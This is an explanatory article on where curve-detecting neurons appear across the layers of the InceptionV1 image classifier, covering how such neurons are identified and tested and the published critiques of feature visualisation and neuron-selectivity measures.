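# Locating Curve Detectors by Layer in Convolutional Image Networks, and What a Feature's Layer Can Show

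## Layers, neurons and features in a convolutional image network

A convolutional neural network is a program that sorts images into categories by passing them through a long series of filtering steps. Its designers group the steps into layers, and each layer contains tens or hundreds of learned filters, which researchers call neurons. Many neurons respond to patterns that have no simple name, but some are easier to describe. A curve detector, for instance, is a neuron that responds to curved edges near one preferred orientation, over a range of radii and largely regardless of colour or texture.

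Olah, Cammarata and colleagues found curve detectors in four consecutive layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. The standard answer to which layer holds them is mixed3b, the third of the four, which has the cleanest examples. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) used the curve detectors in mixed3b as its first example of neurons that people can understand, and that family of ten neurons is still the best studied. The standard answer can change depending on what counts as a detector or a layer.

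### From pixels to activations

A colour image enters the network as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers (red, green and blue). InceptionV1 takes a grid of 224 by 224 pixels. A filter in its first layer is a smaller grid of 147 numbers, called weights, one for each colour value in a patch of 7 by 7 pixels. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each colour value by the matching weight, adds up the products, and adds one more learned number, the bias. It then moves the filter along and repeats the calculation across the image, an operation called convolution.

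Such a sum can detect simple patterns in an image. For example, in a greyscale image, a 3 by 3 filter whose rows are all −1, 0, 1 is a crude detector of vertical edges with the bright side on the right. On a patch of even brightness, the products cancel and the sum is 0. On a patch whose left and middle columns are black (0) and whose right column is bright (10), each row contributes 10 and the sum is 30. On the mirror image of that patch, the sum is −30.

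The network then sets every negative sum to zero. This step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, write as relu(x) = max(x, 0). In the toy case the 30 survives and the −30 becomes 0, so a reversed edge and a blank wall give the same output. Without some step of this kind, a stack of convolutions would amount to one big weighted sum of the pixels, and the extra layers would add nothing. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation at that position:

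activation = max(0, bias + sum of weight × input)

A filter produces one activation at each position it visits, and these activations form a grid called the neuron's activation map, or channel. Researchers count the filter as one neuron because it uses the same weights at every position, so "ten curve neurons" means ten filters. In mixed3b, each of these neurons produces a 28 by 28 map for every image, and the high activations show roughly where in the image the curve is.

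From the second layer on, filters run over the channels of the layer below instead of over pixels. A 3 by 3 filter over 64 channels has 576 weights, one for each channel at each of the filter's nine positions. The weights can combine simple detectors into more complicated ones. For example, a filter would respond to a shallow arc if it had positive weights on a horizontal-edge channel in the middle and on channels for slightly tilted edges on either side.

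Between some layers, the network shrinks the grid by pooling. InceptionV1 uses max pooling, which takes the largest value in each 3 by 3 neighbourhood of a channel, moving two positions at a time. This halves the grid's width and height and loses some detail about exact position, but the number of channels stays the same.

*Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo et al., 2019) defines the receptive field as the size of the region in the input that produces a feature. It measures how much of the picture can influence a given neuron. For a neuron in InceptionV1's first layer, that region is the 7 by 7 pixel patch under the filter. Each later step with a filter or pooling window of width k widens the field by k − 1 times the product of the strides of all earlier steps, so a 1 by 1 filter adds nothing. A step's stride is the number of positions its filter or window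 moves at a time. The first layer has stride 2, so the 3-wide pooling step after it adds 2 × 2 pixels, and the field grows from 7 to 11 pixels wide.

### InceptionV1 from the input to mixed4a

In *Going deeper with convolutions*, Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) describe GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, which they designed for that year's ImageNet challenge. Programs in the challenge had to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. They named the network in homage to an older one, LeNet. They count 22 layers with learned parameters, 27 layers if pooling is included, and about 100 separate building blocks. Researchers who study the network's neurons divide it into fewer, named stages and call each stage a "layer".

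| Stage | What it does | Output grid | Neurons (channels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| input | | 224 × 224 | 3 colour values |
| conv2d0 | 7 × 7 convolution, stride 2 | 112 × 112 | 64 |
| pooling | 3 × 3 maximum, stride 2 | 56 × 56 | (64) |
| conv2d1 | 1 × 1 convolution | 56 × 56 | 64 |
| conv2d2 | 3 × 3 convolution | 56 × 56 | 192 |
| pooling | 3 × 3 maximum, stride 2 | 28 × 28 | (192) |
| mixed3a | four parallel branches | 28 × 28 | 256 |
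| mixed3b | four parallel branches | 28 × 28 | 480 |
| pooling | 3 × 3 maximum, stride 2 | 14 × 14 | (480) |
| mixed4a | four parallel branches | 14 × 14 | 512 |

The first five layers, conv2d0 to mixed3b, have 1,056 neurons between them. Conv2d1 and conv2d2 are counted separately here, but Szegedy and colleagues put them in a single row of their table, as one stage with a depth of two. A reader who counts rows in that table will therefore get a different number for every later layer.

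The mixed layers need more explanation. The designers wanted to process the image at several scales at once, so each mixed layer sends its input down four branches in parallel. Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Branch Specialization*, describe a branch as a sequence of layers that temporarily has no access to the parallel information. In mixed3b, which receives 256 channels from mixed3a, the branches are these:

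- 128 filters of size 1 × 1, which combine the incoming channels at a single position;
- 128 filters of size 1 × 1, followed by 192 filters of size 3 × 3;
- 32 filters of size 1 × 1, followed by 96 filters of size 5 × 5;
- a 3 × 3 maximum that leaves the grid at its full size, followed by 64 filters of size 1 × 1.

Padding around the edges keeps all four outputs at the same height and width, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Multi-Branch Networks (GoogLeNet)* explains, so the network can stack them into one block of 128 + 192 + 96 + 64 = 480 channels.

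The small filters at the start of the second and third branches reduce computation. A 5 × 5 filter would need 6,400 weights to cover all 256 incoming channels, but it needs only 800 to cover 32. The small filters are also learned, and each has its own ReLU, so part of mixed3b is, strictly speaking, two layers deep, although these filters aren't counted in the 480. Olah and colleagues multiply the two sets of weights together and treat the pair as one step, and they acknowledge that this ignores the ReLU in between.

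Layer names can be confusing because they differ between sources. Researchers often shorten mixed3b to 3b and add the neuron's number, so 3b:379 is neuron 379 in mixed3b, one of the ten curve detectors. PyTorch, a popular software library for neural networks, calls the same layer inception3b. TF-Slim, an older library, gives the letter "a" to the pooling step that comes first, which shifts the later letters by one. Its Mixed_3b is therefore mixed3a, and its Mixed_3c is mixed3b, the layer with the curve detectors.

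Networks with the same name can also differ. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.googlenet* uses 3 × 3 filters in the branch that should have 5 × 5 ones, which is a known bug according to a comment in the code. It also rescales the output of every convolution by batch normalisation, a technique introduced after InceptionV1. Someone who loads that model and looks up neuron 379 in inception3b has no reason to expect a curve detector there, because the numbering of neurons within a branch is arbitrary and a separate training run can put a given feature under any of the numbers.

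The network's design does not assign curve detection to mixed3b or any other layer. The designers fixed the number and size of the filters, and training set the weights. During training, a program gives the network a labelled photograph, compares the network's output with the correct label, and adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The labels are names of objects, such as "Siberian husky" and "Eskimo dog". Szegedy and colleagues worried that the error signal would fade on its way back to the early layers, so they attached auxiliary classifiers partway up the network, the first just after mixed4a. These classifiers were also trained to name objects. Because no part of the training specified curves, finding out where the network detects them takes an investigation.

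### Features, directions and representations

At each position on its grid, mixed3b outputs 480 numbers, one for each neuron. These can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a 480-dimensional space, which is where the field gets terms such as "direction". Olah and colleagues define a direction as a linear combination of the neurons in a layer, which here means the sum of the 480 activations after each is multiplied by a fixed coefficient. A single neuron is the simplest direction, with a coefficient of 1 for itself and 0 for the rest. Combinations are worth considering because some neurons respond to several unrelated things, and because a network can spread one feature over many neurons, which Olah and colleagues call superposition.

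Olah and colleagues' glossary defines a feature as a scalar function of the input, which means that the function takes an image and returns one number. Even the average brightness of the image would fit this definition, but they narrow it in two ways. They propose that a neural network's features are directions, and often simply individual neurons. They also call a feature *meaningful* if it genuinely responds to a property people can put into words, such as the presence of a curve or a floppy ear, though the response may be noisy. In practice, researchers also use "feature" for the property itself, as when they say that a neuron detects a curve feature. Olah and colleagues presented the view that networks are built out of meaningful features as a deliberately speculative claim, and the field was divided about it.

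A representation is the space formed by the activations of all the neurons in a layer. One can think of it as the collection of all the features in that layer.

These definitions tie every feature to one layer. A direction combines neurons from only one layer, so a neuron for upward-facing curves in mixed3a and a similar neuron in mixed3b are two features, however alike their responses. A family is also limited to one layer and is a set of features that detect small variations of the same thing, such as curves at different orientations. "The curve feature of InceptionV1" therefore does not refer to a single feature, and a search for its layer can return several layers.

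### Where the question came from

The earliest hint of curve detectors comes from pictures that Zeiler and Fergus published in 2013, and others noticed it later. Zeiler and Fergus wanted to see which patterns excite neurons beyond the first layer, where the weights can no longer be read as a small image. For each of the nine strongest activations of each neuron they displayed, they set all the other activations in the layer to zero and ran the signal backwards through the network to the pixels. Curved shapes are visible in some of the results. Their network had eight layers and differed from InceptionV1. In describing its second layer, they mentioned "corners and other edge/color conjunctions" but not curve detectors.

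Early descriptions of InceptionV1 did not single out curves. In the appendix to *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) showed images generated to excite the neurons of each mixed layer. They wrote of layer 3b, "Textures become more complex, but are still very local."

In mid-2018 Chris Olah noticed that the curve neurons form a family, and he began plotting how each one's response changes with the orientation of the curve. That year he also started trying to explain neurons through their weights. Nick Cammarata took up both lines of work, and the group, by then at OpenAI, published the results in the online journal Distill as a series called Circuits. The first article, *Zoom In*, appeared in March 2020. The group started with curves for tactical reasons, since almost everyone agreed that networks contain edge detectors, many researchers doubted that they contain detectors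 for ears or faces, and curves lie between the two.

A longer article later in 2020 examined how the ten curve detectors in mixed3b behave and compared them with those in the neighbouring layers. The group had expected to spend a week on the curve family but spent months. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out from the weights how the network builds these neurons, and used the same ideas to construct an artificial set by hand. In April 2021, Voss and colleagues published their study of which features collect in which branch. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, looked for specialised branches in mixed4a to mixed4e, using small auxiliary networks that pick out directions instead of taking the neurons one at a time.

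## What counts as a curve detector

Finding the layer that contains curve detectors requires a rule for deciding which neurons count. A neuron that responds to curves might respond just as strongly to something else, so responding to curves isn't enough. The OpenAI group addressed this problem in its article on the ten curve neurons in mixed3b. The group could easily show that an image reliably contains a curve when one of these neurons fires strongly, meaning that its activation is far above zero. It expected more disagreement over four further claims, which it defended with different tests.

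| Claim | What it means | Main tests |
|---|---|---|
| Causality | The neuron responds to the curve itself, not to something that tends to appear with curves | Optimised images; tracing a response back to the layer below |
| Generality | It responds to curves of many radii, colours, brightnesses and textures | Drawn curves |
| Purity | It does not also detect something unrelated | Photographs from every level of activation, labelled by hand |
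| Family | Together, the neurons cover all orientations | Rotated photographs; curves drawn at every angle |

A neuron can satisfy one claim and fail another. A clock detector would fire reliably at images with curved rims but would fail on causality if the hands and numerals set it off. A neuron that fired for both curves and cat faces would fail on purity. The family claim concerns all ten neurons, so testing a single neuron can't settle it. Most of the detailed tests used one neuron, 3b:379, because some tests took a lot of manual work.

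Olah and colleagues give seven arguments for calling these neurons curve detectors. Four are based on how the neurons respond to optimised images, photographs, drawings and rotated photographs, and the other three on the weights.

### Images made to excite a neuron

Feature visualisation produces an image that activates a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. The program starts from random noise and calculates how to change each pixel to raise the neuron's activation. It changes all the pixels slightly in that way and repeats, often hundreds of times. Without further constraints, the result tends to be noise that people can't interpret, so researchers usually shift or crop the image at each step and limit its fine detail.

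The optimised images for the curve neurons in mixed3b always show a curve. Its two sides have contrasting colours, and short lines stick out from it at right angles, an effect the group calls combing. A single image could miss a second kind of pattern that activates the neuron just as strongly, so the group also made several images at once with a diversity term, which rewards differences between them. They all still showed curves. For 4e:55, a neuron in a later layer, the same method produces cat faces, furry legs and the fronts of cars.

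Olah and colleagues argue that this establishes a causal link, because the program added everything in the image to make the neuron fire more. Photographs are less direct evidence of what makes a neuron fire. Many of the photographs that excite 3b:379 most are of clocks, so someone who saw only those might conclude that it detects clocks.

To find out what in a photograph made 3b:379 respond, the group traced the response back one layer, to mixed3a. They multiplied each mixed3a activation by its weight to estimate how much that neuron, at that position, raised or lowered the value of 3b:379 before the ReLU. This estimate is approximate because it ignores the extra ReLU inside the branch. The group then generated an image that excites the same mixture of mixed3a neurons. For photographs that strongly excite 3b:379, these images show curves.

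### Doubts about optimised images

The argument for causality relies heavily on feature visualisation, and later research has questioned how trustworthy the method is. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) first built networks for which it produces misleading images. They added a few units to InceptionV1, including a classifier that could tell photographs from optimised images with 99.49% accuracy. In one example, the altered unit passed on a feather unit's response to photographs but a donut unit's response to optimised images, so feature visualisation produced a donut for a unit that, in photographs, responded only to feathers. Doing this to the whole last layer reduced the network's accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a different network, they made the visualisations of all 512 units in one layer nearly identical, with no loss of accuracy.

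These experiments used altered networks, unlike the one in which the OpenAI group found curve detectors, so they prove only that a neuron's optimised image can misrepresent its ordinary behaviour. A further test by Geirhos and colleagues is more worrying because it used an unaltered InceptionV1. At each layer, they compared the activations caused by optimised images for ten of the network's output classes with those caused by photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 was the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 was the similarity between photographs of different classes. Through the first two thirds of the network, the optimised images scored close to 0, which means that an optimised image of a cat caused activations about as similar to those from a cat photograph as an aeroplane photograph would.

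This is weaker evidence about curve detectors than it may seem. Geirhos and colleagues tested only output units, chosen because the correct answer for each is known. A neuron in mixed3b has four named layers below it, which respond to edges, lines, textures and small shapes. Geirhos and colleagues accept that an optimised image may differ from photographs in such low-level features. Comparing the activations in conv2d2 and mixed3a for an optimised curve and a photographed one would apply their check to 3b:379. The traced responses partly address this, since they start from photographs.

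Geirhos and colleagues also prove that, for neural networks in general, knowing a function's highest and lowest values and the inputs that produce them does not guarantee that someone can predict its value for any other input, or even whether that value will be nearer the top or the bottom of the range. Another function with the same extremes can always behave quite differently in between. This is a worst case, and they leave open how often training produces such functions. The OpenAI group had raised a similar worry in 2020, when it noted that a neuron might behave completely differently at lower activations. The natural response is to measure the neuron across the rest of its range, as the tests with photographs and drawings do.

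In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested how much people learn from optimised images. Online participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and chose which copy would excite a given InceptionV1 unit more. Those who had seen optimised images for the unit were right about 67% of the time, as were those who had seen photographs that strongly excite it. Participants who had seen neither were right 60% of the time. The units came from the 3 × 3 and pooling branches, so they did not include 3b:379, which is in the 5 × 5 branch. Curve neurons may well be easier to interpret than the average unit, but the experiment gives no reason to prefer optimised images to photographs.

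Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore rather than to confirm, and always alongside other evidence such as photographs. Others have tried to repair the method. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a photograph instead of noise and penalises changes that move the network's intermediate activations too far from the original. Its images for output classes followed the network's usual path more closely than real photographs did on average. *VITAL* (2025) looks for an image whose activations in earlier layers are distributed like those of real images, rather than one that maximises the activation. These repairs are promising, but the evidence that the curve neurons detect curves doesn't depend on them, because the OpenAI group had already combined several kinds of test.

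### Photographs at every level of activation

An optimised image shows what drives a neuron to the top of its activation range, which 3b:379 very rarely reaches. Its pre-ReLU activation averages about −200 across the dataset. It fires in only 11% of cases, and stronger activations are exponentially rarer.

The group sampled photographs at random from all parts of this range. The strongest activations came from curves that resembled the optimised image. Weak activations came from curves that were too flat or slightly off-angle. Values near zero came mostly from straight lines and from images without arcs, and the most negative values came from curves turned more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation. Gorton (2024) takes a similar precaution in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, sampling from ten equal intervals between zero and the highest activation, because the top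 images alone can mislead.

Cammarata then labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing their activations. He drew a fixed number from each band of 100 units of activation and sorted them into four groups:

- curves close to the preferred orientation that cross most of the image;
- imperfect curves, with at least one significant flaw;
- opposing curves, more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation;
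- images without a curve.

The groups separated cleanly by activation, which supports the claim of purity. But many images that he had not labelled as curves or imperfect curves also made the neuron fire.

The result looks worse for recall, the share of all curves that the neuron detects. Strong responses are extremely rare. When each activation band is weighted by its frequency in the dataset, the neuron responds weakly or not at all to most of the images labelled as curves.

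The group answers that labelling errors may make up most of this count. In an invented example of 1,000 image patches, one contains a clear curve and makes the neuron fire strongly, while 890 contain no curve and don't make it fire. If the labeller mistakenly sees a curve in 2% of those 890, he adds about 18 "missed" curves. Leaving aside the patches with weak responses, recall comes out near 5%, even though the neuron missed nothing. For this reason the group published no precision-recall curve, the usual plot of a detector's misses against its false alarms.

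The group used a different measure, the contribution to expected activation, which multiplies each activation level by how often it occurs. A patch with an activation of 500 therefore counts fifty times as much as one with an activation of 10. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's output. The measure is reasonable because later layers receive the activation itself, and an activation of zero adds nothing to their sums. Still, 55% is not overwhelming. The group attributes the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire, but the percentage alone doesn't rule out a weak second function.

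All the labels also came from one person, an author who knew what the neuron was supposed to detect. Hiding the activations prevented him from matching his labels to them, but he still had to judge what counted as a curve. After hundreds of images he began to see afterimages and couldn't tell whether faint curves were real. The group traced the neuron's responses to images in which he had found no curve, and many contained subtle ones. It concluded that 3b:379 seemed to be better than a human at spotting them. That may be right, but the traced images show each photograph through the neuron's own weights, so any faint run of edges that excites the neuron will tend to look like a curve, and the check isn't independent. A second labeller working only from the photographs would have been more convincing.

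### Drawn curves and rotated photographs

Clear curves are rare in photographs, and photographs aren't labeled with the orientation or radius of the curves they contain. The group therefore wrote a program to draw simple curves at many orientations and curvatures, a method borrowed from neuroscientists who study vision. Some drawings raised the activation of 3b:379 to 24 standard deviations above its average for the dataset.

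That figure is impressive, but less so than it would be if the activations of 3b:379 followed a bell curve, in which case such a value would essentially never occur. Their distribution has a much longer tail. If the neuron fires in 11% of cases and its activations fall off exponentially, about two patches in a million would excite it as much as the best drawings, by a rough calculation.

The group plotted the responses with orientation on one axis and curvature on the other. The strong responses form a triangle because the neuron responds to a wider range of orientations when the curve is tighter. This makes sense geometrically, since a tight curve turns through many directions along its length, and a full circle turns through all of them, while a nearly straight curve has hardly more than one.

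The group also varied the colour of the drawings and whether the shapes were filled in. Like the photographs, these tests suggest that such details matter little. This is the best evidence for generality. *Curve Circuits* adds some support, because its hand-built neurons respond to drawn curves much as the natural ones do, over a range of radii and orientations. That comparison is only weak evidence of purity, however, because a neuron with a second function could still respond normally to curves.

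The edges of the triangle are wispy. At some points, a barely visible change in orientation or curvature shifts the activation by several standard deviations. The group called the curve detectors fragile and expected that less orderly changes to the pixels could affect them even more. So 3b:379 generally responds to curves over a range of radii, but it will largely ignore some curves within that range. One drawing, or a handful, is therefore a poor test, because a researcher who picked the wrong few could reject a neuron that a finer grid of drawings would show to be a curve detector.

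To support the claim that the curve neurons form a family, the group rotated photographs that excite one of them. Each neuron's response forms a bell shape around its preferred orientation, and as one neuron stops firing, the next one starts. This suggests that the neurons detect rotated versions of the same thing.

A radial tuning curve shows such results in a single circular plot. The researcher draws curves at orientations around the full circle and records the neuron's response to each. Each response becomes a point whose direction from the centre gives the curve's orientation and whose distance gives the strength of the response. A neuron with one preferred orientation produces a single lobe that points in that direction. Gorton, who repeated the test with drawn curves, measures the responses in standard deviations, which makes it easier to compare neurons whose activations differ in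 scale. The plot has no separate axis for the curves' radius, so it can't show how wide a range of radii a neuron responds to.

The group plotted the ten mixed3b neurons together and found two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. The neurons therefore don't cover every orientation equally well, and the claim that together they span all orientations is only roughly true.

Repeating these tests on PyTorch's copy of InceptionV1 could give different results, and so could using the copy in Lucent, a feature visualisation library. Gorton found that Lucent's copy handled one normalisation step slightly differently from the original, and that this significantly changed the model's behaviour.

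### Lines, corners, circles and double curves

A straight line is the limiting case of a curve as its radius grows, and no particular radius separates curves from lines. So it isn't surprising that the curve neurons respond a little to straight edges within a narrow band of orientations. The group treats this as a natural extension of curve detection rather than a second function. The definition depends on how strongly a neuron responds to lines. Olah and colleagues report that the curve detectors do not fire strongly for straight lines, and they exclude neurons that mainly detect lines.

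Corners are a harder test because a neuron that responded to any shape with roughly the right orientation would also respond to them. The group drew angles and rotated them. The neuron responded weakly whenever one arm lined up with the middle of its preferred curve, and most strongly when the two arms together came closest to the shape of that curve. The group then rounded off the corner in steps, and the strongest response grew with each step. This is good evidence that the neuron responds to the bend and not just to edges at a suitable angle. Olah and colleagues therefore don't count neurons that prefer sharp corners as curve detectors.

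A large circle contains curves at every orientation, so a curve neuron should respond to the part of the rim that matches its own orientation. A circle detector needs several curves in the right arrangement, so Olah and colleagues do not count it as a curve detector. They also exclude neurons for spirals, S-curves, hourglass shapes and three-dimensional curvature, because these too use curves as components of something else. The rule is harder to apply in mixed4a, where a neuron that looks like a detector of upward-facing curves responds in practice to the tops of cups and pans.

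InceptionV1 also contains double curve neurons, which respond to curves at two very different orientations. The group calls them curve detectors of a kind but doesn't include them in the family of ten neurons in mixed3b, though they help fill the gaps those ten leave. A definition that requires one preferred orientation excludes them. This is somewhat unsatisfying, because such a neuron may represent two ordinary curve features at once, and a count of single neurons would then miss both.

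### Selectivity and the case against object detectors

Some researchers doubt that the word "detector" suits any neuron in the hidden layers, the ones between the input and the output. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, examined neurons that seemed to detect particular objects, mostly in an older image classifier called AlexNet. They compared several measures of selectivity, which is how well a neuron's activation separates one category from all the others:

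- *Precision* is the share of the most strongly activating images, usually the top 60, that belong to one class.
- *Class-conditional mean activation selectivity* is (A − B) / (A + B), where A is the neuron's average activation for the class and B its average for all other images.
- *Maximum informedness* is the highest value of recall + specificity − 1 at any threshold. Recall is the share of the class above the threshold, and specificity is the share of other images below it.

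These measures can disagree badly. One AlexNet neuron had a precision of 0.98 for monarch butterflies, far above the 0.75 that earlier researchers had required of an object detector, and it scored 0.92 on the second measure. But the 60 images that activated it most included only 59 of the 1,241 butterflies in the set, and 72 butterflies did not activate it at all. At the threshold with the best informedness, more than 99% of the images above the threshold were not butterflies.

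Gale and colleagues also looked at 25 neurons in layer 4e of InceptionV1 that earlier work had identified as bus detectors. Even for the best of these neurons, only 58 of the 100 most strongly activating images showed a bus, and for several, none did. They concluded that networks of this kind do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

This finding doesn't count against curve detectors. Gale and colleagues scored neurons against object classes, in layers later than mixed3b. A curve detector should do badly on their test, since clocks, wheels and cups all have curves. They suggest that the butterfly neuron responds to some unknown feature that is more common in butterflies than in other classes, which is close to how the OpenAI group thinks about neurons.

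Their reasoning about evidence does carry over, though. Even if every top image contains a curve, we can't learn anything from those images about the curves the neuron missed. Gale and colleagues suggest a fairly modest standard, which is that a detector should, at some threshold, have more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. Going by the hand labels, 3b:379 would probably fail, at least on photographs.

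But even a good detector can fail this standard if its target is rare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1% of image patches contain a suitable curve, and that a neuron fires for 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Out of 10,000 patches, it fires for 90 with a curve and 990 without one. Although it separates the two groups well, 92% of the patches that make it fire are false alarms. It also fires in about 11% of cases, as 3b:379 does. For rare features, then, measuring how the proportion of curves changes with activation strength, as was done with Cammarata's labels, is more informative than counting every case above zero.

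In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) offer a way to choose between measures. If a neuron responds to all pets and nothing else, a sound measure should score the label "pet" above both "animal" and "dog". A measure that uses only the activating images gives "animal" a perfect score, because all of those images show animals. One that uses only images of dogs gives "dog" a perfect score, because all of those images activate the neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures by checking whether the score changed when they made the labels too narrow or too broad. Only five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, F1 and intersection over union. F1 combines misses and false alarms in one score. Intersection over union divides the number of cases with both the feature and a response by the number with either. Oikarinen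 and colleagues use "recall" for what Gale and colleagues call "precision".

For 3b:379, the equivalent of "animal" is "edge", since every strongly activating image with a curve also has an edge. The top photographs fit both descriptions, but the neuron responds much less to drawings of straight lines and corners than to drawings of curves, which favors "curve". The equivalent of "dog" is something like "clock rim", but that is too narrow because drawings of plain arcs with no clock also excite the neuron strongly. The evidence that "curve" is the right description is therefore good. It is much less certain how many of the curves in ordinary photographs the neuron catches, and finding out would take a large random sample with several labellers.

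Gale and colleagues concede that how selective a detector must be is a question of terminology, but the choice affects where one finds curve detectors. If a neuron qualifies whenever its top images show curves, several layers of InceptionV1 will have them. If it must also not respond to any other orientation, there will be fewer.

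## The layers of InceptionV1 in which curve detectors were found

The number of InceptionV1 layers known to contain curve detectors depends on the definition of a curve detector and on how thoroughly people have searched. In 2020 the OpenAI group published a survey of the neurons in the first five layers, conv2d0 to mixed3b. It grew out of Chris Olah's effort to spend at least a little time thinking about every neuron in the network.

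### Sorting neurons by hand

The group worked out what the 1,056 neurons do from their optimised images, photographs that excite them, and the weights connecting them to the layers before and after. It then sorted the neurons into families and published the lists in one file per layer.

The group called these families ad hoc. It suspected that some are real, but it described many others as categories of convenience or said that it had low confidence in them. It wrote whole articles about a few neurons but gave many others only a few minutes. It left open whether the families reflect real clusters in the network or are just a way of sorting that people find helpful.

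In the conference talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) estimated that the group had categorised about 80% of the neurons in early vision, which leaves roughly 200 of the 1,056 uncategorised. One of these is neuron 44 in conv2d1. Gorton later found that it responds to a mixture of brightness gradients at various orientations, colour contrast and edges, so it would not have fitted into any single family.

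Besides features the group expected, the survey found some that nobody in the group had predicted. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes fifteen such neurons in mixed3a, which respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. The evidence for the curve family in mixed3b goes beyond a few minutes' inspection, because the group went on to test it in many other ways. The curve neurons in the other layers have had much less scrutiny.

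### From edges to curves

The group found no curve detectors in conv2d0 or conv2d1. Most neurons in conv2d0 (85%, according to the newsletter Dynamically Typed) are either Gabor filters, which respond to an edge or stripe at a particular angle, or colour contrast detectors, which respond to one colour on one side and an opposing colour on the other. A single Gabor filter misses edges that are slightly out of place or have their dark and light sides swapped. In conv2d1, neurons combine several Gabor filters, including ones with opposite weights, so they respond to an edge at a given angle more or less regardless of its exact position or which side is dark.

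Simple shapes first appear in conv2d2. About a quarter of its neurons detect lines, and others detect corners, tiny curves and, in one case, a very small circle. The group describes two types of curve detector here:

- *Concentric curves* are small detectors that prefer several curves nested inside one another, all facing the same way.
- *Combed edges* respond to a line with several shorter lines sticking out of it at right angles, and they also respond to curves.

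Combed edges are the weakest candidates on the group's list, because they seem to be mostly line detectors, which Olah and colleagues exclude. Concentric curves are stronger candidates, although they respond more strongly to a pattern of curves than to a single curve.

Neurons of both types also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, 180 degrees from the preferred orientation. The group calls these responses echoes. On a radial tuning curve, an echo appears as a small second lobe opposite the main one.

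A likely explanation is that a shallow arch and the shallow bowl it becomes when turned upside down both have a nearly horizontal edge in the middle. A neuron that relies partly on that edge will respond somewhat to both. After a quarter turn the edge is vertical, and the response should disappear. This fits the group's observation that the shape detectors in conv2d2 still fire moderately for incomplete versions of their shapes.

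Human vision has something similar to the echoes in InceptionV1. Bell, Gheorghiu and Kingdom (2009) measured an illusion in which looking at one curve for a while changes how curved the next one appears. The illusion was strongest when both curves had the same orientation, weakened quickly as the experimenters rotated the first curve, and rose to a second peak at 180 degrees. The similarity is suggestive, but it can't explain why InceptionV1's neurons have echoes.

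In mixed3a, Olah and colleagues found curve detectors that no longer require nested curves. They call these "early" curve detectors, to distinguish them from the "full" ones in mixed3b. The early detectors resemble the full ones in many ways and supply much of their input, but they still have echoes, which are weak second responses to another orientation. They count as curve detectors if the definition requires a single preferred orientation, since the main lobe is much larger than the echo, but not if it rules out any response to other orientations.

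The ten curve detectors in mixed3b have no echoes. They respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, in an image 224 pixels wide. No neuron covers certain orientations, although Gorton later found directions that fill several of these gaps. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports similar "holes" in some other families of features, where a rotated or otherwise transformed copy of the feature is missing.

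The count of ten also depends on a narrow definition of "curve detector". *Branch Specialization* counts 30 curve-related features in mixed3b by including double curves, circles, spirals and S-shapes.

| Layer | What the group found | Response to other orientations | Main doubt about counting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | Gabor filters, colour contrast | | No curve detectors |
| conv2d1 | Edge detectors that tolerate small shifts | | No curve detectors |
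| conv2d2 | Concentric curves, combed edges | Weak echo at 180° | Prefer nested curves or combed lines |
| mixed3a | Early curve detectors | Echo at 180° | The echo |
| mixed3b | Ten full curve detectors | No echo | Gaps at some orientations |
| mixed4a | Several curve-like neurons | Two other angles, in the case of 4a:406 | May detect objects |

The layers also differ in the size of the curves they detect. In their study of transformed copies, Olah and colleagues show the same arrangement of weights recurring at a larger scale in later layers. Small-curve detectors in the conv2d layers combine into a small circle detector in mixed3a, and large-curve detectors in mixed3b combine into a large circle detector in mixed4a. Mixed3b may therefore be the wrong layer to search for a detector of very small curves, even though its curve detectors are cleaner.

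### Neuron 4a:406 and the upper boundary

The last layer with curve detectors is harder to identify than the first. Mixed4a follows a pooling step, and *Feature Visualization* had already described a marked increase in complexity there in 2017, with even parts of objects beginning to appear. The OpenAI group found several curve detectors in mixed4a but thought they were better understood as detectors of particular things in the world.

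The group's example is neuron 406, which responds in photographs to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. The group concluded that it is better viewed as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions, although the orientations it responds to suggest a detector of upward-facing curves with a confusing secondary response at two other angles.

This is plausible, but photographs of clocks excite 3b:379, and 4a:406 could likewise be a curve detector that responds to cups and pans only because they contain curves. The secondary responses support the group's interpretation, since a plain curve detector shouldn't have them and other parts of a rim might produce them. But the group did its hand labelling only for 3b:379. A more direct test would be to check whether 4a:406 responds much more to a drawing of a complete ellipse than to an isolated arc from its edge.

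The group gives 4a:406 as an example of how subjective interpreting neurons can be. People usually treat curves and coffee cups as different kinds of thing, and the two are separate in most of the network, but in mixed4a it takes judgement to decide whether a neuron counts as a curve detector. The range of layers with curve detectors runs from conv2d2 to mixed4a if neurons like 4a:406 count, and ends at mixed3b if they don't.

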